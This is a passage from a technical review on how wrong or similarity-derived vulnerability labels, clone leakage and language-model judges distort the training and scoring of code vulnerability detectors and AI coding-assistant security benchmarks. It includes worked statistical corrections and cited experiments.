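Researchers who study search engines have measured circularity directly. In their field, a label records whether a passage is relevant to a query, and some competition organisers have begun to use a language model instead of human assessors to assign it. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-sorted the results of each system in a 2024 search competition with Umbrela, the language-model labeller that the organisers had used. They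 then scored the systems with both Umbrela's labels and human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 (out of 1) by Umbrela's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the human labels. Among the top five systems, the two sets of labels ranked most pairs in opposite orders. That last result is weak evidence because it rests on only five systems and 27 human-judged queries, but the inflated scores are stronger evidence.

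The re-sorting also improved the systems' scores against the human labels. Umbrela's relevance labels are decent, so copying them helps. Similarly, a vulnerability classifier that imitates a similarity labeller may be useful to an auditor, but its score against that labeller's labels cannot show how useful it is.

### Embeddings, seeds and clones

A classifier can learn a similarity labeller's mistakes in several ways, most directly through a shared embedding. If the labeller marks everything close to a seed, a classifier that uses the same embedding can reproduce the labels by learning where the seeds are. It cannot distinguish two functions that the embedding places at the same point, as a word count does with the faulty and the repaired `withdraw`. Both functions get the same label and the same verdict, so the test counts both verdicts as correct even though one is wrong.

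Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested something very close to this in search. They turned eight models that score a passage's relevance into labellers, in some cases by setting a threshold on the score. Each labeller rated the search system built on its own model highest, and systems from the same family of models next. Choosing a different but related embedding for the classifier would therefore probably reduce the problem but not remove it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that language-model judges ranked search systems built on language models above reference systems, although human judges had ranked the reference systems higher.

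For some pairs of functions, no method that looks only at the code can tell which one is labelled vulnerable. *Security Is Relative* (2026) lists pairs of C and C++ functions from the same project that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. In one pair, from the programming language mruby, the two versions of a function differ by a single character. One is labelled safe because a commit had just fixed one flaw, and the other is labelled vulnerable because a second flaw was still there.

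If a researcher uses the same seeds to label the training data and the test data, any mistake in a seed appears in both, even when the embeddings have nothing in common. The classifier learns the mistake from the training labels, and the test labels count it as correct. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2024), in *You can't handle the (dirty) truth*, describe the same problem in pseudo-labelling, where a model trained on a small labelled set labels more data and then trains on the result. These methods generally treat the initial labels as perfect and never revise a label once added, so an early mistake persists through every later round.

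The third route is through clones on both sides of a random split, which let a classifier answer from memory, as LineVul apparently did on D2A. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, writes the effect on an average score as

measured score = (1 − *d*) × score on distinct files + *d* × score on surplus copies

where *d* is the share of the dataset that consists of surplus copies. If the classifier has memorised the copies, the second score is close to perfect.

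Leakage of this sort rewards memory over understanding, and with similarity labels the classifier memorises the labeller's errors along with its correct labels. The share *s* in the formula above is roughly the share of test functions that have a near-copy in the training data, because near-copies usually match the same seed and get the same label. Allamanis estimated this share for ten published code datasets under a random 60:40 split. It ranged from 6% to 78%, and in eight datasets it was above 9%, the point beyond which the copying classifier scores higher than the good one. These datasets were not labelled for vulnerabilities, and most hold whole files, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

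Evertz, Risse and colleagues (*Chasing Shadows*, 2025) deliberately added test data to the training data of vulnerability detectors. F1 rose almost linearly with the share of the test set leaked, and a 20% leak raised it by about 0.08 to 0.11. The formula above gives 0.09 for the same share, though a match this close is partly luck.

In one large Java dataset, splitting by project cut the share of test files with a near-copy in the training data from 24% to 9%. But neither splitting by project nor splitting by seed corrects a wrong label.

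### Why more data does not help

A larger test set reduces random variation in a score, but not the error caused by wrong labels. With 100,000 functions instead of 1,000, the margin of error shrinks by a factor of ten. The good detector's apparent F1 will be very close to 0.57 and the copying classifier's will still be 1.00, so the wrong ranking will look more certain.

More training data can make the problem worse, because the classifier trains on more examples of each systematic mistake and a test function is more likely to have a clone among them. Extra examples would tend to average out random labelling mistakes, but the labeller gives every close copy of the repaired `withdraw` the same wrong label, so these mistakes don't average out.

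A researcher also can't assume that label errors make a result conservative. Huang and colleagues calculated how strongly prices respond to announcements, once with the official dates and once with the contaminated list. The false events made the response five minutes later look weaker by one measure (1.65 hundredths of a percent instead of 2.53) and stronger by another (0.317 instead of 0.271). Nobody could have known the direction of either error without the official dates.

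It helps to add new information, such as hand-checked labels, seeds for other kinds of flaw, or attempts to exploit the code. Even a few hundred labels based on such information can reveal an error that a million more similarity labels would repeat.

### Label errors and rankings in image recognition

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), the best-known study of test labels and model rankings, looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets, mostly of pictures. A program picked out suspicious labels, and for most of the sets five online workers examined each one. The study estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

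When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the ImageNet labels and compared 34 models on the whole test set, the ranking hardly changed. People sometimes wrongly cite this study as proof that label errors had scrambled the ranking.

The ranking of the 34 models changed sharply when only the mislabelled images were counted. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Part of this reversal was unavoidable, because every original label in that subset is wrong and a model that matches it cannot match the correction. But the large models matched the wrong labels more often, even though they had never seen these images in training. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that such models had learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

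They then removed correctly labelled images at random to imitate a test set with more errors. In the full set, about 3% of the labels were wrong and had a clear correction. When that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels.

A few percent of wrong labels may do little harm to a ranking of models, but somewhat more can put the worse model first. The 9% figure applies to only two particular models, so it shouldn't be used as a general limit. Still, most of the audited vulnerability datasets have far more wrong labels than that, and similarity labels have the systematic kind of error that the larger models reproduced.

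### Rates of insecure code

In tests of AI coding assistants, the labeller judges the programs directly, so its errors go straight into the result:

observed rate = true rate × *a* + (1 − true rate) × *b*

The same labeller, with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, labels code from two hypothetical assistants. The first writes insecure code 20% of the time and the second 10%.

| Assistant | True rate | Insecure code caught | Safe code wrongly flagged | Observed rate |
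|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 16% | 4% | 20% |
| Second | 10% | 8% | 4.5% | 12.5% |

The first assistant's measured rate is correct only because the labeller's misses and false alarms happen to cancel. The second assistant looks worse than it is. The order of the two is still correct, and it always will be if the labeller has the same error rates for both assistants and *a* is greater than *b*. But the gap between them shrinks, here from 10 points to 7.5.

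The assistants' order can change if the labeller's error rates differ between them. Suppose the first assistant writes flaws unlike those in the seeds, and the labeller catches only 30% of them. Its observed rate is then 6% + 4% = 10%, so it looks safer than the second assistant even though it writes twice as much insecure code. In this example, the order reverses when the labeller's recall for the first assistant falls below 42.5%.

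False alarms can have the same effect. If the second assistant writes the repaired version of `withdraw`, a similarity labeller may flag much of its safe code. At a false-positive rate of 15%, its observed rate would be 8% + 13.5% = 21.5%, higher than the first assistant's 20%.

Both cases seem plausible for similarity labels, because the labels' error rates depend on how much the code looks like the seeds, and assistants write code in different styles. How often this happens in practice is unknown.

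### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the labeller's error rates are known, the formula for the observed rate can be turned round:

true rate = (observed rate − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It gives the correct rates for the two assistants, (20 − 5)/75 = 20% and (12.5 − 5)/75 = 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

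The correction works only if *a* and *b* differ. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, point out that if *a* equals *b*, the labeller flags safe and vulnerable code equally often, so the observed rate contains no information about the true rate. If *a* is only slightly larger than *b*, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error in the inputs.

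The correction also needs good estimates of both error rates. In an example by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty arises because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, so the test's false-positive rate is poorly known. The rest comes mainly from the small size of the survey.

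With even fewer examples, the formula can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected four rates using a specificity based on three labels, and three of the results were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge that reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives zero or less, however carefully the judge's recall was measured.

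The most important condition for comparing assistants is that the error rates are the same on the code under test as on the code used to estimate them. In the example with unfamiliar flaws, the first assistant has an observed rate of 10%. A researcher who assumes 80% recall will correct this to 6.7%, although the true rate is 20%. The second assistant's rate is correctly adjusted to 10%. The correction therefore widens the worse assistant's apparent lead from 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points.

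Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. He compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, using a third model as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*a* − *b* was 0.09), but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

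The obvious remedy is to estimate the error rates separately for each model. In Fiedler's test this removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A different method did better. It starts from the rate in a hand-checked sample of the model's own answers and adjusts it:

estimate = hand-checked rate + *w* × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the hand-checked ones)

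When the judge is poor, the weight *w* is small, so the judge has little influence. This weighting correctly put Gemma ahead, but the lead it gave, about 15 points, was too large.

The Rogan–Gladen correction saves a lot of work only when a researcher reuses error rates measured on one assistant for other assistants, which is also when those rates are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a labeller judges 1,000 programs from the first assistant, and people check another 250 from the same assistant to estimate the labeller's error rates. Under the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues, the corrected rate would be 20% with a margin of about 5.5 points. The 250 checked programs alone would give 20% with a margin of 5 points.

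A similar correction exists for a classifier's scores. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reviews three methods that recover a test's true recall and specificity from the known error rates of the reference. All three assume independent errors. In the notation used here,

classifier's true positives = (*B* − *b* × *C*) / (*a* − *b*)

For the classifier that copies the labeller, this formula gives a recall of 158%, which is impossible, so the assumption must be false. When a classifier copies only 20% of the labels, the formula gives a believable recall of 96%, but the true recall is 80%.

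### Checking a sample by hand

To estimate *a* and *b*, people have to check a random sample of the code without relying on the labels. The sample must include code labelled safe, or they cannot estimate how much vulnerable code the labeller missed. Most of the tests of similarity search do not include such code.

Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine ImageNet photographs that their program had not flagged as suspicious. About 16% of those labels were wrong too. Because there were so many unflagged photographs, the estimated error rate for the whole set rose from 6% to about 20%.

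A worked example shows what such a check costs. Imagine a dataset of 100,000 functions with the same rates as before. The labeller marks 12,500 as vulnerable, 8,000 of them correctly, and 87,500 as safe, of which 2,000 are vulnerable. A researcher who doesn't know this draws 400 functions at random from each group. On average, reviewers will find 256 vulnerable functions in the first sample (64%) and nine in the second (2.3%). Scaling up to the full groups gives

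vulnerable and labelled vulnerable: 12,500 × 64% = 8,000

vulnerable but labelled safe: 87,500 × 2.3% ≈ 2,000

The labeller's recall is therefore about 8,000/10,000, or 80%, and its false-positive rate is 4,500/90,000, or 5%. Simply pooling the 800 functions would overstate recall as 256/265, or 97%, because the sample contains far too few of the functions labelled safe.

The estimate of recall depends heavily on those nine functions. If *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the vulnerable shares in the two samples, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sample sizes, the 95% margin of error is approximately

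1.96 × *a*(1 − *a*) × √[(1 − *v*₁)/(*n*₁*v*₁) + (1 − *v*₀)/(*n*₀*v*₀)]

With 400 functions in each sample, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true recall could be from 70% to 90%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the functions labelled safe. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the researcher would need to check about 1,800 functions labelled safe, along with the original 400 labelled vulnerable. At five minutes each, the pace that reviewers reported for smart contracts, checking all 2,200 would take around 180 hours.

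Similarity scores can save some of this work, because most of the missed functions probably lie just below the threshold. In SmartEmbed's test on 40 contracts, all nine faulty statements it missed at 0.90 scored at least 0.85. If 5,000 of the functions labelled safe fall in such a band, and the band contains 1,500 of the 2,000 missed vulnerabilities, then checking 200 functions from the band and 600 from the rest would give the same 5-point margin as checking 1,800 drawn from all the functions labelled safe. The researcher must still scale up the results from each group separately, and cannot skip the functions far from any seed, because unfamiliar kinds of flaw would be there.

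Reviewers should work without seeing the labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists as a limitation that its form showed reviewers the automatic judge's verdict, which tends to pull their answers towards it. A similar pull towards the labels would reintroduce the shared errors that the check is supposed to detect.

Each coding assistant in a comparison needs its own hand-checked sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-checked pairs of review comments to correct an automatic judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes the judge's error rates are the same throughout. In a comparison of assistants, that assumption could determine which one looks safer. If people checked 400 programs from each of the two hypothetical assistants, they would find a difference of about 10 points, with a margin of 5, without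 using the labeller.

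## Experiments: training and testing detectors on wrong or duplicated labels

Several teams have corrupted or cleaned training labels and measured the effect on a classifier. Large models pretrained on code lose little accuracy when the wrong labels are random, but much more when the errors follow a pattern, as they do in similarity labelling. Nobody appears to have injected exactly the kind of errors that similarity labelling produces, so applying these results to it takes some inference.

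### Scattered errors and errors with a pattern

The clearest comparison comes from a task unrelated to security. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, trained models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. They started with 75,000 correctly labelled programs, then made some training labels wrong and left the test labels correct. Random noise replaces a label with any of the other 249. Flip noise always replaces it with the next one on the list, so a mislabelled program for problem 17 gets the label 18.

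The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost. The LSTM is a small network trained only on this dataset. CodeBERT and UniXcoder are larger and had already been trained on other code.

| Model | 30% random | 50% random | 30% flip | 40% flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 14.4 | 36.5 | 24.8 | 36.7 |
| CodeBERT | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| UniXcoder | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

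Random noise does the larger models so little harm because it divides the mislabelled programs among many wrong labels. At 50% random noise, half of the programs for a problem still have the right label, and each wrong label is on only about 0.2% of them. At 40% flip noise, 60% have the right label and the other 40% all have the same wrong one.

A vulnerability label usually has only two values, so even a random error flips it to the other value. The 2-point loss therefore doesn't carry over to vulnerability detection, where flipping half the labels at random would leave a detector nothing to learn.

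Nie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)*, found that label errors lowered the F1 of mainstream vulnerability detectors by 20.7% on average in the worst case. Two methods of cleaning the data improved performance by 10.4% on average, but Gong and Massacci (2025), in *When in Doubt Throw It Out*, caution that no independent experiment has confirmed the improvement.

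Even flip noise is milder than the errors of similarity labelling. Wang and colleagues chose at random which programs to mislabel, so each mislabelled program still had plenty of similar programs with correct labels. Suppose the training data contain 11 close copies of the repaired `withdraw`. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, there is about an 8% chance that most of the copies are mislabelled. A similarity labeller will usually mislabel either all 11 or none.

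### Cleaning the labels automatically

A classifier that resists scattered errors can also help to find them. In confident learning, a researcher trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and flags any label that differs from a confident prediction. Wang and colleagues tested this on 60 Devign functions that human reviewers had rechecked, 11 of which had wrong labels. With CodeBERT as the model, confident learning found 8 of the 11 and wrongly flagged one other function. TracIn, which had done best against 40% flip noise, flagged 12 functions, only six of which were mislabelled, so a method's results on artificial noise are evidently a poor guide to how well it finds real errors.

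Confident learning needs a fairly good model to start with, and vulnerability detectors often aren't good enough. Gong and Massacci applied it to 8,000 functions from QEMU, a program that emulates computers, using a detector with a precision of 63% and a recall of 48%. The method flagged between 27% and 38% of the training labels as wrong, depending on the rule used. Removing 2,165 suspect functions raised recall to 77% and lowered precision to 59%.

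However, removing only 94 other functions, on which the model's predictions were ambiguous, had the same effect. All 94 were labelled "vulnerable", and removing examples of a class would not normally make a model flag more of that class. Chance variation between training runs may explain much of the gain.

Croft, Babar and Chen (2022), in *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects*, traced vulnerabilities through 22 releases of Firefox to study flaws that nobody had discovered when the dataset was made. An average release had 20 vulnerabilities that appeared in the security advisories for the next release, 61 that were discovered only later, and 22 that developers fixed without announcing. Anyone building a dataset at the time would have labelled most of the affected files safe.

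Their best method starts from two average embeddings, one for the files with reported flaws and one for all the other files. It treats files closer to the second average as reliably safe. A classifier trained on these files and the ones with reported flaws then relabels the rest. The researchers compared the resulting detector with one trained on the original labels and one trained on labels that included flaws discovered later. AUC in this table is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen flawed file above a randomly chosen clean one.

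| Training labels | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As known at the time | 0.70 | 58% | 2.7% |
| After automatic relabelling | 0.77 | 67% | 3.0% |
| With later discoveries | 0.89 | 73% | 10.0% |

Relabelling closed a little over a third of the gap in AUC. The last row probably overstates detector performance, because when a flaw stays hidden for several releases, nearly the same file appears in both the training and the test data.

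The first step of the method, itself a kind of similarity labelling, was very imprecise at finding wrong labels. It found 56% of the known hidden flaws in the training data, but only 2.9% of the files it flagged contained one of these known flaws. Some of the other flagged files may contain undiscovered flaws. Croft and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the methods they tried is ready to clean a dataset on its own.

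Self-paced learning leaves the labels alone and changes the order in which a model meets them. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, measure the difficulty of each function as

difficulty = 1 − the probability that the model gives to the function's label

The technique recalculates each function's difficulty before each round of training and uses only the functions below a limit, which changes as training proceeds. Functions with wrong labels should look difficult and so do less damage early on. The technique raised F1 by 2.4 points on Big-Vul, 3.6 on Devign and 2.0 on ReVeal, a dataset drawn from Chromium and the Debian operating system.

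The detector's final F1 on Big-Vul was 89.2%. But most of Big-Vul's "vulnerable" labels failed Risse and colleagues' audit, so a higher score there partly means closer agreement with wrong labels. The detector's precision of 90.9% on code from OpenHarmony, a newer system outside these datasets, is more encouraging, although precision doesn't show how many flaws it missed.

All these methods depend on wrong labels differing from the labels of similar code, but when similarity labelling makes a mistake, it gives similar code the same wrong label. If every copy of the repaired `withdraw` is labelled "vulnerable", a model will learn to predict that label with, say, 95% confidence, so confident learning won't flag the copies as errors. Self-paced learning will give them a difficulty of 0.05 and train on them early, while it would rate a correctly labelled copy as difficult and train on it later.

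Simifeat, another method that Wang and colleagues tested, shows the same weakness most clearly because it compares each label with those of the nearest examples in the embedding. It would fail completely when all the neighbours share the same mistake. Even against artificial noise, it was the weakest method on the larger models, with an F1 of 55% to 76% at finding wrong labels in the training data.

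### A detector trained on Slither's labels

*Smart Learning to Find Dumb Contracts (Extended Version)* (Abdelaziz and Hobor, 2023) describes DLVA, a detector for Ethereum contracts that learned from imperfect labels. Abdelaziz and Hobor ran Slither on about 120,000 distinct contracts with public source code, then trained neural networks to predict its results for 29 kinds of flaw from the compiled bytecode alone. They report that DLVA overcame a 1.25% error rate in the labels and found vulnerable contracts that Slither had mislabelled.

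When Abdelaziz and Hobor ran Slither a second time, 1.25% of the labels changed. Of these 1,500 labels, 1,328 went from vulnerable to safe. The two researchers suspect timeouts or randomness in the program. This count misses any mistake that Slither makes every time. The paper also cites a hand check of 50 reentrancy alarms that suggested about 10% were false. DLVA therefore coped with a low rate of more or less random errors, as Wang and colleagues' results would suggest. This result doesn't cover Slither's consistent errors, which a model can learn as easily as the correct labels.

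The evidence that DLVA corrected Slither comes from pairs of nearly identical contracts to which Slither had given opposite labels. Abdelaziz and Hobor read 71 such pairs, which differed only in starting values, spacing or comments. DLVA's main classifier gave both contracts in a pair the same label, and was right for 39 pairs, or 55%. Slither was right for half of the contracts, because it had labelled the two in each pair differently. A coin toss would be right for 39 or more of 71 pairs about a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence that DLVA is more accurate than Slither, whose labels it was trained on.

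Better evidence for DLVA is its 99.4% accuracy on Elysium, a set of 900 contracts whose labels did not come from Slither. Most of these contracts have the same flaw, which lets anyone destroy the contract, so the test is narrow. Still, the result shows that labels from a fallible tool can produce a good detector for well-known flaws. DLVA also scored well on two other test sets, but a contract counted as safe in them only if Slither and other tools had cleared it.

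### Copying the label of the nearest contract

One component of DLVA, the Sibling Detector, labels contracts by similarity and was inspired by SmartEmbed. It turns a contract into an embedding and finds the closest contract in the training set. If that contract is within a fixed distance, the Sibling Detector copies its label, whether "vulnerable" or "safe". If several are almost equally close, it uses the majority label. If none is close enough, the main classifier assigns the label.

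Abdelaziz and Hobor report the accuracy of the two components separately, using Slither's labels as the standard:

| Component | Contracts judged | Share of test set | Agreement with Slither | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling Detector | Those with a close neighbour | 55.7% | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| Main classifier | The rest | 44.3% | 80.0% | 21.4% |
| Main classifier | All | 100% | 86.0% | 14.1% |

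The Sibling Detector also caught 94.9% of the contracts in its group that Slither had flagged. This looks far better than the 56% of copied labels that matched in He and colleagues' data. Much of the difference is probably due to the distance limit, which admits only very similar contracts. The embedding also helps. DLVA uses Slither's labels to train a separate embedding for each kind of flaw, so two contracts can lie close together partly because Slither gave them the same label.

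The 97.4% also measures agreement, so it does not show that 97.4% of the copied labels are correct. A static analyser will usually give the same result for two nearly identical contracts, whether or not that result is right. The figure does suggest that copying labels over very short distances adds few errors to those already in the seeds.

The table also shows how clones affect an ordinary classifier. The main classifier agreed with Slither on 86.0% of all test contracts but only 80.0% of those without a close neighbour in the training set, which implies more than 90% for those with one. Abdelaziz and Hobor had removed exact duplicates before splitting the data, yet more than half of the test contracts still had a close relative in training, so removing exact copies is not enough. The drop is much smaller than LineVul's on D2A, but it affects the contracts for which a detector is most needed,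 those unlike any already labelled.

### Labels by committee

Abdelaziz and Hobor (2023), in *Schooling to Exploit Foolish Contracts*, took a different approach with SCooLS, a detector for reentrancy that needs very few human labels. They labelled 502 distinct functions by hand and found 22 vulnerable. Half of the functions went into training and half into a test set, with 11 vulnerable ones in each. SCooLS then labels new functions in rounds:

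1. Train 120 neural networks, which differ in their design, on the labelled functions.
2. Have each network judge 553,665 unlabelled functions. Its vote counts only if it gives a probability of vulnerability below 10% or above 90%.
3. Accept a label if at least 80 networks vote for it, and leave the function unlabelled otherwise.
4. Add the newly labelled functions to the training data and start again.

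The first round labelled 48 functions vulnerable and 529,783 safe. After two more rounds, the totals were 82 vulnerable and 553,322 safe, and only 261 functions remained unlabelled.

The hand-labelled test set is independent of this process. SCooLS found nine of the set's 11 vulnerable functions and raised two false alarms, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 82%. The paper's F1 of 90.5% appears to be the average of the scores for vulnerable functions and for safe ones, which are easier to get right. Slither found all 11 vulnerable functions but raised 11 false alarms, so its F1 by the ordinary definition was 67%.

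With only 11 vulnerable functions, the true recall could be anywhere from about 48% to 98%. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so near-copies may have ended up on both sides of the split. They also give no test score for the networks before the extra rounds, so the result cannot show whether training on machine-made labels helped.

Of the 82 functions that SCooLS had newly marked as vulnerable, 14 had source code and a published interface. The researchers read all 14 and judged ten (71%) to be truly vulnerable. An automatic attack program stole money through six of those ten in a simulated blockchain, which is strong evidence that those six labels were correct.

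Most of the four errors were near misses, such as a contract that can never receive money or a payment that can go only to one fixed address. The committee offers limited protection against such mistakes because all 120 networks learned from the same 250 functions, so a gap in those examples affects every vote.

### Pairs that differ by a single line

A detector trained on similarity labels has little chance to learn that a small edit can repair a flaw. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues built the VulGate dataset to teach this (*Data and Context Matter*, 2025). It contains 236,663 C and C++ functions, about half of them vulnerable, and includes many hard negatives, which are safe functions that closely resemble a vulnerable one. The two functions in each pair have a cosine similarity of about 0.90 and often differ by only one line or word. In one example, the vulnerable function copies text with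 `strcpy`, which ignores the size of the destination, and the safe one uses `strncpy` with a limit.

In such a dataset, similarity labelling at any threshold below 0.90 would mark the safe function in a typical pair as "vulnerable", so the most instructive examples would have the wrong labels.

*Data and Context Matter* claims that hard negatives significantly reduce false positives and help detectors on unfamiliar projects. Older detectors do very badly on new code. Safdar and colleagues cite VulDeePecker and SySeVR, whose F1 fell from about 85% on their own benchmarks to 12% and 19%, respectively, on ReVeal. Gong and Massacci cite another comparison that implies an F1 of 31% for SySeVR on ReVeal, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Part of the drop also occurs because only about one function in ten in ReVeal is vulnerable.

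By contrast, Safdar and colleagues report that their best model, a version of UniXcoder, lost only 4–6% when they tested it on PrimeVul. This result doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives, because the model also had cleaner labels and could process longer functions. VulGate also includes functions from PrimeVul, so some of the test code may not have been entirely new to the model.

Hard negatives are particularly useful in contrastive training, which pulls together the embeddings of functions with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. With correct labels, it would separate the two versions of `withdraw`. If a similarity labeller had marked both as vulnerable, training would pull them together, and the resulting embedding would be worse at recognising repairs than the one that produced the labels.

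Near-identical code with opposite labels is useful only if the labels are right. *VulValidate* (2026) compared function bodies after removing comments and evening out the spacing. Of 25,807 distinct bodies labelled vulnerable, 2,707 (10.5%) also appeared with a safe label. In a test set, even the best detector is marked wrong on one of the two copies. In training data, such contradictions are at least a sign that something is wrong, but similarity labelling would remove that sign.

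### How to test similarity-driven errors

An experiment on similarity labelling would need to separate the place where errors fall from the number of errors. It should start with code whose labels are reliable and that contains both faulty and repaired versions of each flaw. Planted flaws would be suitable because a program can generate thousands of them, along with their repairs. The researcher would put all close relatives on the same side of the split and then prepare three sets of labels for both the training and the test data:

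- correct labels
- similarity labels, made from a few seeds and a threshold
- random-error labels, with as many false positives and false negatives as the similarity labels but on randomly chosen functions

Training one classifier on each set and scoring it against all three would give nine results. Theory supplies a prediction for an idealised classifier that learns every consistent pattern in its training labels and averages out the rest. For the labeller used in earlier examples, with 80% recall, a 5% false-positive rate and one function in ten vulnerable, the F1 scores would be:

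| Training labels | Scored on correct labels | Scored on similarity labels | Scored on random-error labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Similarity | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Random errors | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first column shows the harm from errors in training data alone, and each row shows how errors in test data change a fixed classifier's score. The most informative comparison is between the scores of 0.71 and 1.00 in the first column, which belong to two classifiers trained with equally many wrong labels. If real classifiers trained in these two ways scored about the same, the worry about similarity labels in training would be largely misplaced. That could happen if a model had already learned to tell a flaw from its repair by training on other code.

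The researcher should repeat the test with a classifier that shares the labeller's embedding and one that doesn't, since the first would probably copy more of the labeller's errors. It would also help to report how often each classifier both flags the faulty version of a pair and clears the repaired one. A classifier that gives both versions the same label scores zero on this measure, whatever its F1. 400 independent pairs would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points.

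## Benchmarks of AI coding assistants: how they decide that code is insecure

A benchmark of AI coding assistants cannot take its labels from an existing dataset, because each assistant writes new code. It has to judge that code afterwards, using a set of attacks, a language model, a static analyser, or a comparison with code already known to be faulty or repaired. None of the benchmarks described below judges code by embedding similarity, though a 2022 study of GitHub Copilot comes closest. Static analysers cause some of the same errors because they also rely largely on what code looks like.

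### Attacking the code

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks a model to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. It has 392 tasks, made by combining 28 applications, such as an online calculator, with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs each finished backend in an isolated container, checks with ordinary tests that it does its job, and then attacks it with exploits written by security experts. For the calculator, these exploits are attempts to run the attacker's own code on the server and to exhaust the server's resources.

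Some exploits send only requests that any user could send. Others inspect what the application leaves behind, for example by searching its database for badly protected passwords. Neither kind depends on the programming language, so the same exploits work for all 14 frameworks. A backend counts as secure only if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds.

When the benchmark came out in early 2025, the best of 11 models managed this for 35% of the tasks, and exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. Those models are now old, but the method of judging is still relevant. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is secure, so Vero and colleagues call their score an upper bound on security.

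SecEvalPlus uses the same principle on a smaller scale. Its 140 Python tasks target the 25 weaknesses that the CWE catalogue ranks as most dangerous, and each task has functional and security tests. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used both benchmarks to test how reliable static analysers are on code written by language models. They also used a third benchmark, RiskyPy, which needed a different way of deciding whether code is insecure.

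### A language model as judge

RiskyPy consists of 73 Python tasks. Lunghi and colleagues kept a task only if a small model could solve it and an analyser flagged a stronger model's solution. The analysers were Bandit and Semgrep, which look for risky patterns in code. Using them to judge the programs as well would have been circular, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 decide whether each program contained a vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

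To check this judge, two software engineers independently labelled 50 of the programs. They agreed on only 33 of them. One was much stricter than the other, calling 17 programs secure where the other called 30 secure. At those rates, two people labelling at random would agree on 46.8% of programs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.66 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) = 0.36

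A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge agreed slightly more with each engineer (0.46 and 0.47) than the engineers agreed with each other. On the 33 programs where the two engineers agreed, the judge gave the same answer as them on 28, or 85%. With so few programs, the true figure could be from about 68% to 95%. The judge seems to be about as reliable as one of these engineers, who were not very reliable.

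### What an analyser's flag is worth

Lunghi and colleagues then compared the analysers' flags with each benchmark's verdicts, but only for programs that worked. They tested three open models: Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. They used the 84 BaxBench tasks in Python whose answer fits in one file. The two larger models attempted every task three times.

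| Benchmark and model | Working programs | Insecure | Precision of flags | Recall of flags | Insecure programs left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench, Qwen 14B | 12 | 66.7% | 70.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 67 | 61.2% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 58.5% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 166 | 41.0% | 38.6% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
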